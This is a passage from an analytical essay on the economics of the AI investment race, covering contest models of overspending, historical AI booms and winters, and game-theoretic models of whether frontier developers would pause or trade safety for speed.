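| 5 | $48 billion | $240 billion | $12 billion |

A developer with no rivals would win the prize for almost nothing. With five, the contest uses up four fifths of the prize.

Two developers would both gain by agreeing to halve their spending to $37.5 billion each. Each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise from $75 billion to $112.5 billion. But either could then secretly raise its spending to about $69 billion and expect a profit of about $125 billion, so the agreement wouldn't last without some way to enforce it.

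The formula assumes that a developer that outspends its rival four to one is four times as likely to win. If it were only twice as likely, every spending figure in the table would halve. Spending could matter this little because a developer has to outspend its rival heavily to gain a small advantage when scores rise with the logarithm of compute. But customers can reverse this effect if most of them switch to whichever model is slightly better.

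### Taking customers and finding new ones

The prize in Tullock's contest has a fixed size, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from its spending. AI spending, however, also enlarges the market, because better and cheaper models attract customers who would otherwise not buy AI.

Suppose $100 billion of total spending brings the industry $200 billion in revenue, and revenue doubles whenever spending quadruples. Suppose also that each developer's share of the revenue equals its share of the spending.

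| Developers | Total spending | Total revenue | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 2 | $225 billion | $300 billion | $75 billion |
| 3 | $278 billion | $333 billion | $56 billion |
| 5 | $324 billion | $360 billion | $36 billion |

A single developer stops spending at $100 billion, because each additional dollar would bring in less than a dollar. Three competing developers continue to $278 billion. At that point, another dollar of spending raises the industry's revenue by only 60 cents. The developer that spends it still gets a full dollar because it takes the other 40 cents from its rivals, and only those 40 cents are wasted for the industry as a whole.

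A company counts the profit it will make from a new product but ignores the profit that the product destroys elsewhere, an effect economists call business stealing. As a result, it can innovate more than is good for society. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) applies this idea to AI, drawing on a model of innovation by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Their model also includes reasons for too little research: an inventor doesn't capture everything its customers gain, and later inventors build on its work for free. Investment that is too high for the industry may therefore not be too high for society, though neither of these effects protects shareholders from losses.

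The two kinds of spending are hard to tell apart in a company's accounts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls the hyperscalers' capital spending partly defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It proposes that yearly AI revenue should cover wear on the equipment, running costs and the cost of capital. For a $100 billion data centre that lasts five years, costs $10 billion a year to run and is financed at 10 per cent, these costs total $40 billion a year.

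A hyperscaler could pass this test just by keeping customers it already has. If it would lose $40 billion in yearly sales without a new data centre, the data centre is worth building, even though the industry gains no new revenue. Much of the growth in AI revenue does seem to come from new uses, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud business have all grown quickly at the same time. But total growth doesn't show whether the latest spending brought in new customers or took existing ones from competitors.

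### A model of the AI investment race

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have tried to estimate how much AI companies overinvest. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the companies as competing for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. They can finance their spending with debt and circular deals. Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's numbers to match company accounts and disclosed deals. In the cautious baseline, the companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. If demand is less elastic, they invest around three times that amount.

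Elasticity determines how much new business extra capacity can attract. In the earlier example, suppose quadrupling the industry's spending raised its revenue by only 41 per cent instead of doubling it. Three developers would then together spend 4.3 times as much as one would alone, up from 2.8 times, because when demand grows little, most of what a company gains from extra spending is revenue taken from its rivals.

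If companies invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their investment is excess, and the share rises to two thirds if they invest three times the efficient amount. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned $720–740 billion of capex for 2026, so the excess would be roughly $240 billion at the lower ratio or $490 billion at the higher one. These are only rough illustrations, because some of the capex isn't for AI and the ratios come from a model of the whole sector.

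In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the race also makes a bust more likely, because companies commit early to get a head start. Suppose two companies can each buy $100 billion of chips now or wait a year to see how demand develops. Each company's chips will be worth $150 billion if demand is strong and $60 billion if it is weak, with equal odds. The expected profit is $5 billion from buying now and $25 billion from waiting, since a company that waits will buy only if demand is strong. But if the first buyer takes the market, a company that waits alone gets nothing, so both buy now. If demand turns out weak, the industry has spent $200 billion on chips that neither company would have bought if both had waited.

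Debt makes the bad outcome worse. If a company's chips fall in value to $60 billion, it can survive if it borrowed $40 billion but not if it borrowed $80 billion. In the second case, its lenders have to sell the chips, and the companies best able to use them are short of money too. If the chips fetch only $30 billion in this fire sale, the lenders lose $50 billion instead of $20 billion. *The AI investment race* finds that such losses grow with debt, because AI hardware has few other uses. It also finds that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust, and that only very productive AI can sustain the boom.

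Rungcharoenkitkul also traced how trouble at one company could spread to others through their financial links. One failure is more likely to set off others when a few companies account for most of the links. A cloud company with $10 billion in reserve can survive the failure of one of ten customers that each owe it $3 billion, but not the failure of a single customer that owes it $30 billion. The winner-take-most assumption also makes this risk more serious, because suppliers will depend on fewer customers if only a few developers win.

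The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a contest model by the same economist to compare total AI capex commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030. It calculates the sector's surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt service, in two scenarios. In the first, AI earns everything the companies expect, and in the second, its productivity is half as high and some of the financing disappears. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up, and it can turn negative in the second scenario. The report adds that shortages of chips and electricity may increase over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies.

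These results depend heavily on assuming that most of the reward goes to a few companies, that spending more than rivals helps a company become one of them, and that companies have to commit before they know demand. The depth of the bust also depends on how much the hardware is worth outside AI. Leases and chip orders that run years ahead are good evidence of early commitment. But company accounts can't show what the same companies would have spent without rivals, so the 1.5 is a theoretical estimate, not a measured one.

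### Will only a few developers win?

The BIS says the investment race "may be partly driven by" the perception that only a few companies will dominate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, repeats the claim without the "may". This belief can raise spending even if it is wrong. Pichai and Zuckerberg have said that spending too little is the greater risk, which suggests that some of the largest buyers hold a similar belief.

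The strongest reason to expect few winners is the fixed cost of staying at the frontier. In the $300 billion contest, suppose each developer also needs $30 billion for a basic research programme before it can compete at all. Three developers can afford this out of an expected profit of $33.3 billion each, but a fourth would reduce that profit to about $19 billion. If the prize doubled, four could stay. *Power Couple* (2026), a model of two AI developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices, likewise ends in monopoly when the market is too small to support both. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, expected a winner-takes-all race to keep the number of teams small. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

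A company that owns a cloud business can spread such costs further. As *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains, it can share fixed costs among many services, reserve scarce chips, give developers free cloud credits and build its model into software that customers already use. Those customers then face switching costs.

Access to capital may also protect a leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a leader can reinvest its AI income in computing power faster than its rivals can respond, even if they learn its methods. Anthropic's recent history is evidence against this. At the end of 2025, its revenue run rate was less than half of OpenAI's. Within a year it had closed most of that gap, although the two companies count revenue differently. The argument leaves out outside investors, who gave Anthropic the money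 to catch up.

The repeated changes of leader among the best models also support this. Several companies are also growing at once, which is weaker evidence during a shortage, when customers that one developer turns away will go to another. It will be stronger evidence if it continues after the new data centres open. Developers also specialise to some extent. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of free users. Open-weight models probably won't stop one company from having the best model, but if they pushed prices down enough to halve the $300 billion prize, they would also halve spending in the contest.

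The lasting winners may be cloud companies, since one that rents to several developers can do well whichever of them wins. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that hyperscalers gain twice from circular financing, as suppliers and as shareholders. It calls the developers' dependence on them "an existential structural condition". That seems too strong for Anthropic, which now rents from several competing suppliers and has raised a lot of money by selling shares.

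This evidence suggests that one developer is unlikely to take the whole market. A market with three to five large developers looks much more plausible, and the winner-take-most assumption could still hold there.

### If there are many winners

Having several winners doesn't by itself reduce spending. In Tullock's formula, *x* / (*x* + *Y*) can be a developer's share of the market instead of its chance of winning. Each of three equal developers then gets a certain $100 billion instead of a one-in-three chance of $300 billion. The average payoff and the average gain from spending another dollar are the same, so a developer that doesn't mind risk still spends $66.7 billion. One that fears bankruptcy might spend more, because it no longer risks winning nothing.

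Developers spend less to compete when fewer customers are willing to switch. If half of the $300 billion comes from customers who won't switch, and the three developers already share them equally, they compete for only the other $150 billion. Their total spending falls from $200 billion to $100 billion. If each developer had a separate $100 billion market that its rivals couldn't enter, none would spend anything to win customers from the others. They would invest only to attract new customers or to serve existing ones more cheaply.

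In Vickers's model of a series of inventions, fierce competition for customers can leave one company increasingly dominant, while milder competition lets companies keep overtaking each other. Frontier AI currently looks more like the milder case, but a price war could change that by driving out developers that can't afford to cut prices.

A larger market also gives developers more to compete for. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, companies race towards AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value. In a winner-take-all race, a developer that falls far behind may give up because it has little chance of winning. If second and third place pay well, a trailing developer has the revenue to train another model and a reason to keep trying. Sharing the market may therefore lower the risk of a bust while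 keeping more developers at the frontier.

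## How earlier periods of AI and earlier investment booms differed

AI research went through three periods of growth before the present one. From 1956 to the mid-1970s, governments paid for most of it. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, which followed rules to imitate a specialist's decisions, and Lisp machines, the expensive computers designed to run them. From about 2012 to 2019, large technology companies developed deep learning, the method behind today's models, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules.

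Nobody has comparable totals for these periods, so the table gives one example of the sums involved in each.

| | 1956 to mid-1970s | 1980s | 2012 to 2019 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Mostly the US military | Business customers, investors, governments | Advertising and software companies | Customers, investors, lenders |
| Example | US speech programme: $3 million a year | US expert-system tool vendors: $105 million income in 1989 | DeepMind: £477 million loss in 2019 | Anthropic: $33.2 billion revenue in nine months of 2026 |
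| What an extra dollar bought | More research, with uncertain results | More rules for one narrow task | Better models, by an unknown amount | Better models, by a roughly predictable amount |
| How soon revenue came | After decades, if at all | Within a year or two | Quickly, but inside existing products | Within months |
| Width of the market | A few public sponsors | Large firms and defence projects | The companies' own services | Most office work, and consumers |
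| What ended the growth | Sponsors wanted practical results | Cheaper computers, costly upkeep, fewer defence projects | Nothing, but costs outgrew research budgets | It hasn't ended |

### Research without customers

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM also helped, but around 1960 an internal report advised the company against broad support for AI. Much larger sums came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), which opened a computing office in 1962. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

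In the equations for the investment-to-profit loop, revenue *R* was zero and outside capital *E* paid for everything. Researchers didn't need customers, but they needed the support of a handful of officials. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on programs that could understand continuous speech. Five years later, a system called Harpy came close to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had never fully agreed on how to test the systems. Some officials judged the programme a failure, and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase.

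Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program with roots in this research, went on sale in 1997, more than 20 years later. With a loop delay of 22 years, even a loop gain of 10 would raise spending by only 11 per cent a year.

Political pressure ended the easy funding. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the US military to research with a direct use for its own operations. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical survey of AI in 1973, and the science research council cut funding for the field. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, says British AI took ten years to recover.

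People later called such periods of lost funding and interest "AI winters". The first American winter was milder than the name suggests, and researchers seem to have lost more freedom than money. The National Research Council found that DARPA's support for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, though the agency cut robotics and demanded more tangible results. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American computing society's AI group almost tripled between 1973 and 1978. Phillips, however, describes DARPA's AI funding as declining by the late 1970s.

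### When AI first made money

The 1980s are harder to explain, because AI was useful to businesses but its growth still stopped. The best-known expert system was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which parts each computer needed. By one estimate, it saved the company $40 million over six years. American Express used another system to support credit decisions, and airlines used expert systems for scheduling and maintenance, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*.

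Fear of a rival also brought money into AI. In 1981 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, in which government, industry and universities aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, co-wrote a book warning Americans about the project. He had also co-founded the AI companies Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain from the alarm. Phillips says the book helped direct funds into AI, but that fears of Japanese superiority proved unfounded.

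DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council reports that the program also attracted a great deal of industry investment and venture capital, so private investors were already betting on AI.

Hardware companies were the first to grow and later declined the most. Symbolics, founded in 1980 by a group mostly from MIT's AI laboratory, launched its first Lisp machine in 1981. The machines had a technical advantage. An MIT prototype stored a short test program in 160 bits, while the PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer, needed 576. But companies such as Sun Microsystems soon sold much cheaper ordinary workstations that ran the same programs well enough.

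Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Service income doubled to $25.5 million, far too little to make up the difference. They mostly blame the company's management, because nearly everyone they interviewed had a different idea of what Symbolics was for. Part of the fall coincided with the end of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, for which DARPA had funded many expert-system projects that used Symbolics machines. Some of the company's commercial revenue had therefore been public money.

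Software sales held up better. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter, estimated that American tool vendors' income rose 19 per cent, from $87.8 million in 1988 to $104.7 million in 1989. It warned readers not to trust any specific number, but declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted prosperous years for vendors whose tools ran on customers' mainframe computers.

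Expert systems became a small niche. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) found that the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion forecast. A 1997 review put the North American market at about $250 million. In *What did the final weeks/months of the AI Winter look like*, Larry Masinter (2025) remembers no sudden crash, but says money for specialised AI hardware and software dried up slowly as people found other ways to solve their problems.

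### Why the profits didn't pay for better systems

To build an expert system, developers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the rules the specialist seemed to follow, tested them and repeated the process. A faster computer produced the same answers sooner but didn't add to the system's knowledge. Rules for configuring a computer were useless for diagnosing a blood infection, so developers had to start nearly from scratch on each new task. Work on MYCIN, a medical system built at Stanford, lasted from 1972 to 1980.

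Maintenance then used up the budget for expert systems, and XCON became too expensive to maintain. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. Suppose, for illustration, that writing or rewriting a rule costs $1,000 and a third of all rules need rewriting each year. A team with $1 million a year can write 1,000 rules in its first year, but once the system has 3,000 rules, the whole budget goes to rewriting them and the system stops growing.

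Training a modern model has steeply diminishing returns too. But each improvement applies to many tasks and reaches every customer at once, whereas another thousand rules for XCON helped only Digital Equipment.

The companies that sold the tools also captured little of the value. Digital Equipment kept XCON's savings. Most medium-sized tools sold for $5,000 to $8,000, and the buyer then had to build its own system. Phillips says many customers lacked the expertise to do this. Vendors therefore sold consulting as well, and Texas Instruments earned far more from advice than from tools, according to Cutter Information Corp. A consultancy can make money, but it has to hire more people to sell more, so it doesn't benefit from falling costs as a software company can.

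Gill casts some doubt on this technical explanation. He followed up systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992, while most of the rest had fallen out of use. The failures generally happened because users hadn't accepted the systems, the developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or nobody had managed the move from building a system to maintaining it, rather than because the systems had missed technical or economic goals.

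Two of those causes, the loss of developers and trouble with maintenance, fit the technical explanation quite well, because a system that depends on rules handwritten by a few people is fragile when they leave. The other two don't fit it, and they could affect AI products today. Whatever the cause, a customer that had abandoned its expert system had no reason to buy another tool, so the industry's revenue didn't grow enough to pay for developing much better ones.

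### Deep learning inside profitable companies

Deep learning cost very little at first. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they trained in about six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Google soon hired all three, and in 2014 it bought the London laboratory DeepMind.

DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million on revenue of £266 million, almost all of it from other companies in the Alphabet group. Alphabet made a profit of about $34 billion that year, so it could afford to keep covering such losses. *Financing the AI boom* notes that the big technology companies had also long carried less debt than other firms.

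These companies also already had billions of users, so they could put a better neural network into search, translation, photo sorting or advertising within months and never had to sell it separately. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the companies earned from AI, and the companies didn't have to persuade investors or governments each year that they would earn more from it.

There was no third AI winter. The largest projects came to cost more than independent laboratories could raise from donors, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The scaling laws published in 2020 gave later investors a reason to fund larger training runs.

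### Railways, fibre and data centres

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger, relative to the economy, than anything in AI so far. In 1846 Parliament passed 263 acts for new railway companies, with 9,500 miles of planned routes, according to From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*. About a third of the lines were never built. Share prices doubled within two years, UnHerd reports. *Revolutionary road*, a press article, says investment rose from 5 to 13 per cent of British national output between 1844 and 1847. The figure presumably covers all investment, but railways were the main reason for the rise. Investment then fell by half, and unemployment doubled.

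As a share of US output, AI investment in 2025 appeared smaller than investment in some earlier booms. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that AI investment had reached 1.2 per cent of US output, compared with 1 per cent for telecoms at its peak and 6 per cent for American railways. *Financing the AI boom* put AI investment at around 1 per cent, half the size of the 1990s rise in information technology spending.

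Those comparisons are already out of date. The four largest data-centre buyers plan capital spending for 2026 equal to roughly 2.3 per cent of a US economy of about $32 trillion. Some of that money goes abroad and some isn't for AI, but as a share of the economy the boom has probably passed the telecoms boom by a wide margin and is now about as large as the technology boom of the 1990s, though still well below the railway boom.

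Suppliers lent money to their customers in the 1990s too. In 1998 the telephone equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company, to build a network with Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001 and left Lucent with heavy losses. Nvidia earns far more than Lucent did, so it could survive a similar failure more easily, but it too is financing customers who buy its products. Railway contractors sometimes financed projects in a similar way, by accepting shares as payment.

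Much of the spending in the AI boom goes on equipment that stays useful for less time than the railways and optical fibre built in earlier booms. Many railway lines from the 1840s still carry trains, and optical fibre can stay in the ground for decades. *Financing the AI boom* uses a common rule of thumb that the building accounts for only a quarter of the cost of a new data centre, and computers and other equipment for three quarters. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres just before a crash, six years later it might have $25 billion of useful buildings and a lot of outdated chips.

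The investors who funded the railways and the fibre often didn't benefit from them. Passengers and manufacturers gained from Britain's rail network, while many shareholders lost money. Internet companies later sent their traffic cheaply over fibre that telecoms companies had laid before going bankrupt. The economist Paul Krugman uses the railway mania to show that a technology can transform society without rewarding the businesses that build it. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls such an episode a "useful bubble", according to Mint (2026).

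The AI boom might leave less behind than earlier booms did because chips age so fast. But power connections and research methods last, and trained models might stay useful for longer after a crash, since better ones would probably appear more slowly. For now, suppliers are doing best. Mint reports that by August 2026, five companies that sell heavily to the hyperscalers had returned 100 per cent on average since the start of the year, while the hyperscalers' shares had lost 3.6 per cent.

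### What is new this time

The largest difference from earlier AI is that developers can now buy an input, compute, that has fairly predictably improved their systems' capabilities across many tasks. DARPA in 1971 and Digital Equipment in 1985 had no comparable input. Railway investors knew that more money would buy more track, but each new line served only the towns along it, and companies built the best routes first.

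Fast revenue is not entirely new, since Symbolics was selling machines within about a year of its founding. But a developer today can offer a new model to all its existing customers on the day it is finished, and they can start paying for it without installing anything. An 1840s railway company had to buy land and lay track for years before it sold a ticket. AI revenue is also much larger now. In its best year for product sales, Symbolics took in $114 million including services, which after adjusting for inflation is about what Anthropic now takes in every two days.

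Investors in all these booms paid for future earnings, and they built or planned more than customers turned out to need. Even the fear of falling behind another country was already present in the 1980s. The new features explain why the loop has run much faster than it did for expert systems, but they don't guarantee that earnings will match what investors have paid.

### Will this boom end like the others?

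The canal boom of the 1830s, the railway boom and the dotcom boom all "ended in sharp corrections", according to *The AI investment race*, as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. In the year after the investment booms that *Financing the AI boom* examined, economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. Growth slowed most after the dotcom boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy.

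*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models a cycle in which demand recovers quickly after a bust, companies rush to meet it and build too much again, and each boom and bust is generally larger than the last. The paper compares this to expert systems, where heavy funding created growth that collapsed once the limits of the technology became clear, though it notes that past winters also had intellectual causes. A model like this shows how a collapse could happen, but it can't predict when one will happen or whether AI companies will behave that way.

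Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the worries are probably overblown. She told Barron's, in the article Mint carried, that the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are customers of the hyperscalers, already shows that people will pay for AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* adds that high share prices can be rational when nobody yet knows how productive a technology will be, because even a small chance of enormous profits can justify them. Prices can then fall sharply once investors learn more.

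Wachter's reply is a good answer to comparisons with dotcom companies that had almost no sales, but a weaker one to comparisons with telecoms. Telephone and internet companies had millions of paying customers in 2000, and traffic kept growing after the crash, but they had laid much more fibre than the traffic needed. EconoFact distinguishes a bubble in share prices from a bubble in construction, and either can happen in an industry with real customers.

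A financial crash seems quite possible, perhaps likely if spending keeps growing faster than sales. Another AI winter like the one after the 1980s seems much less likely. Expert systems gave most businesses little reason to keep paying, whereas today's models already do useful work for a wide range of customers and would still be cheap to run even if nobody trained new ones.

A crash could even help the developers that survived it. Those with cash could rent or buy a failed competitor's chips at a fraction of their original price and train larger models on them for a few years, until the chips went out of date.

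## Why a developer expects to lose by pausing

If a frontier developer pauses for three months and its rivals don't, it falls behind. Assume the best models gain about 14.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pause then leaves the developer's next model about 3.6 points below where it would have been. On the AI Futures Project's relation of tenfold revenue for every 15 points, those 3.6 points correspond to a factor of

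10^(3.6/15) ≈ 1.7

Dividing Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion by 1.7 gives $10 billion, so the pause would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $7 billion a quarter until it caught up.

This estimate could easily be wrong for a single company. It assumes that a company that pauses for three months loses three months of growth, and some companies grow faster than others. OpenAI's run rate tripled each year up to 2025, so three months of growth multiplied it by only 1.3. The tenfold relation also comes from a market in which every developer was improving, whereas a developer that pauses alone loses ground to the others. If customers pay mainly for the best model, some will leave, and the loss will exceed $7 billion.

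The loss could also be smaller. Switching costs will keep some customers for a while, and rivals that are short of compute can't serve everyone who wants to leave. A developer that holds back a finished model can keep training its successor, so the loss may end with the next release. Halting training delays every later model too. In either case, the developer still owes rent and other committed payments, which for Anthropic come to roughly $17 billion over three months if they are spread evenly over the year.

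Premise four, that delay is costly, therefore looks right, although the size of the cost is very uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of waiting, which might include avoiding a disaster that would ruin the developer. Economists and AI researchers have built several models that compare these benefits with the cost of delay.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this choice, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

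A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

When none of the *n* teams knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*n* · *e*)

or 1 if that is lower. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own safety level matters less to it. With more enmity, losing hurts more. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases with μ = 1.

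| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | its own capability | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | both capabilities | 67% |

More information can raise the danger because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety too. The danger falls when μ is large, meaning that skill affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

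In this model, the teams choose once and never see how the others respond. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, watch each other closely and can change course, which greatly affects whether a pause can work.

### How much danger would stop a firm

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that react to each other. Each of two firms improves its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still scaling, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever. The hazard, the yearly rate at which this happens, usually rises as the technology advances. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

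If a firm's rival has frozen its technology, the firm keeps scaling as long as this raises its profits at a higher proportional rate than the hazard, which is the rate of risk of a disaster that would wipe out those profits. If scaling adds 30 per cent a year to profits, one more month of it raises all future profits by about 2.5 per cent. At a hazard of 30 per cent a year, that month also brings about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing them all, so the firm is indifferent and stops only if the hazard is higher. A hazard of 30 per cent a year, sustained for a full year, gives a 26 per cent chance of disaster.

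The firm counts only its own losses. Say its future profits are worth $1 trillion, and a disaster would cost everyone else another $9 trillion. A year of scaling adds $0.3 trillion to its value, while each percentage point of hazard has an expected cost of $0.1 trillion to the firm and everyone else together. Someone who counted both would stop at a hazard of 3 per cent, ten times lower than the firm's limit. (This ignores what customers gain from better technology, which would raise the 3 per cent somewhat.)

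Rivalry raises the firm's limit. In one of the paper's examples, scaling adds 30 per cent a year to a firm's profits even if its market share never changes. When the firms are level, scaling seems to add another 50 percentage points a year by taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent.

If market shares were fixed, the firms would stop scaling after about a year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster by then. Because they compete for customers, they may continue for about three and a half years, which raises the chance to 78 per cent. Neither firm gains market share in that time, because both are scaling.

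Much depends on whether stopping really ends the danger. If the danger persists after both firms stop, a firm keeps scaling as long as its profit growth exceeds

yearly rise in hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

If the discount rate is 10 per cent and the hazard rises by 6 percentage points a year, the formula gives 30 per cent when the hazard is 10 per cent, so our firm with 30 per cent growth is just ready to stop. When the hazard is already 50 per cent, the formula gives only 10 per cent, and the firm carries on because it expects to lose everything soon anyway and has little left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It could apply to AI if models that developers have already released stay dangerous.

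### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks and ask what makes coordination hard.

A developer may be reluctant to pause if its rival would be slow to notice, because the rival would keep gaining ground and the danger would continue. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer that both stopped. But in the paper's numerical example, which assumes an extreme hazard of 100 per cent a year, the delay would have to average more than 15 years. With a hazard just above 50 per cent, the lowest level at which those firms want a joint stop, it would still have to average more than about five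 years. Developers usually learn about each other's models much sooner than that, so slow detection alone doesn't look like the main problem.

A worse problem is distrust, since a firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever the danger. In the same example, with news taking two years on average, both firms race to disaster for certain if each sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational. With a hazard of 60 per cent instead of 100, the same formulas give a threshold of about 38 per cent. Firms need more trust to stop when the danger is smaller, because they then lose more by stopping alone, relative to what a joint stop would save.

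Learning sooner that a rival has paused can make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news of a pause takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together on a known date. If it arrives somewhat sooner, each prefers to keep scaling until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about seven months.

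Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model and *Racing to Ruin* seem to disagree about information because they study different kinds. Teams in the 2016 model learn how capable everyone is and can use this only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped and can stop in return. A developer that publishes its test scores might therefore make rivals hurry, while one that lets outsiders confirm it has halted a training run might persuade rivals to halt too.

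### Waiting for safety to catch up

Real pauses are rarely permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, more slowly than the firms can go, and disaster is possible only once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

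Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 30 per cent, and that the same progress by its rival cuts them by 25 per cent. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety.

Each firm's profits grow by 5 per cent a year if both race and 2.5 per cent if both pace. Joint pacing therefore can't last when the hazard is below the 2.5 percentage points a year that racing adds. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, slowing to half speed cuts the firm's own growth by 15 percentage points a year, so it joins the race unless the hazard is above 15 per cent.

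Between 2.5 and 15 per cent, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. In this range, premise five can be self-fulfilling, because each developer that believes its own pause won't stop its rivals keeps going.

When firms are equally advanced but their technology is already ahead of safety, they pause only if safety can catch up soon enough. With a hazard of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the firms in the example would wait for up to about eight years. If safety needed longer than that, they would race, because waiting would mean losing too much growth and being exposed to the danger for too long. A pause therefore becomes harder to justify commercially the longer firms delay it.

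Secrecy makes pacing harder. A developer may have a much better model than the one it sells, and rivals may not find out until release. In the example with a hazard of 3 per cent, pacing breaks down if a developer can hide its progress for more than about six months. With a hazard of 10 per cent, pacing can survive even if progress stays hidden for almost nine years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten the time before rivals find out. That would help most when the danger is modest, because developers are then most tempted to cheat.

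### Racing against a common rule

Both of these models have two firms and invented numbers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster three developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The developers start with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, uses 5 per cent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest.

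A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the future earnings of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

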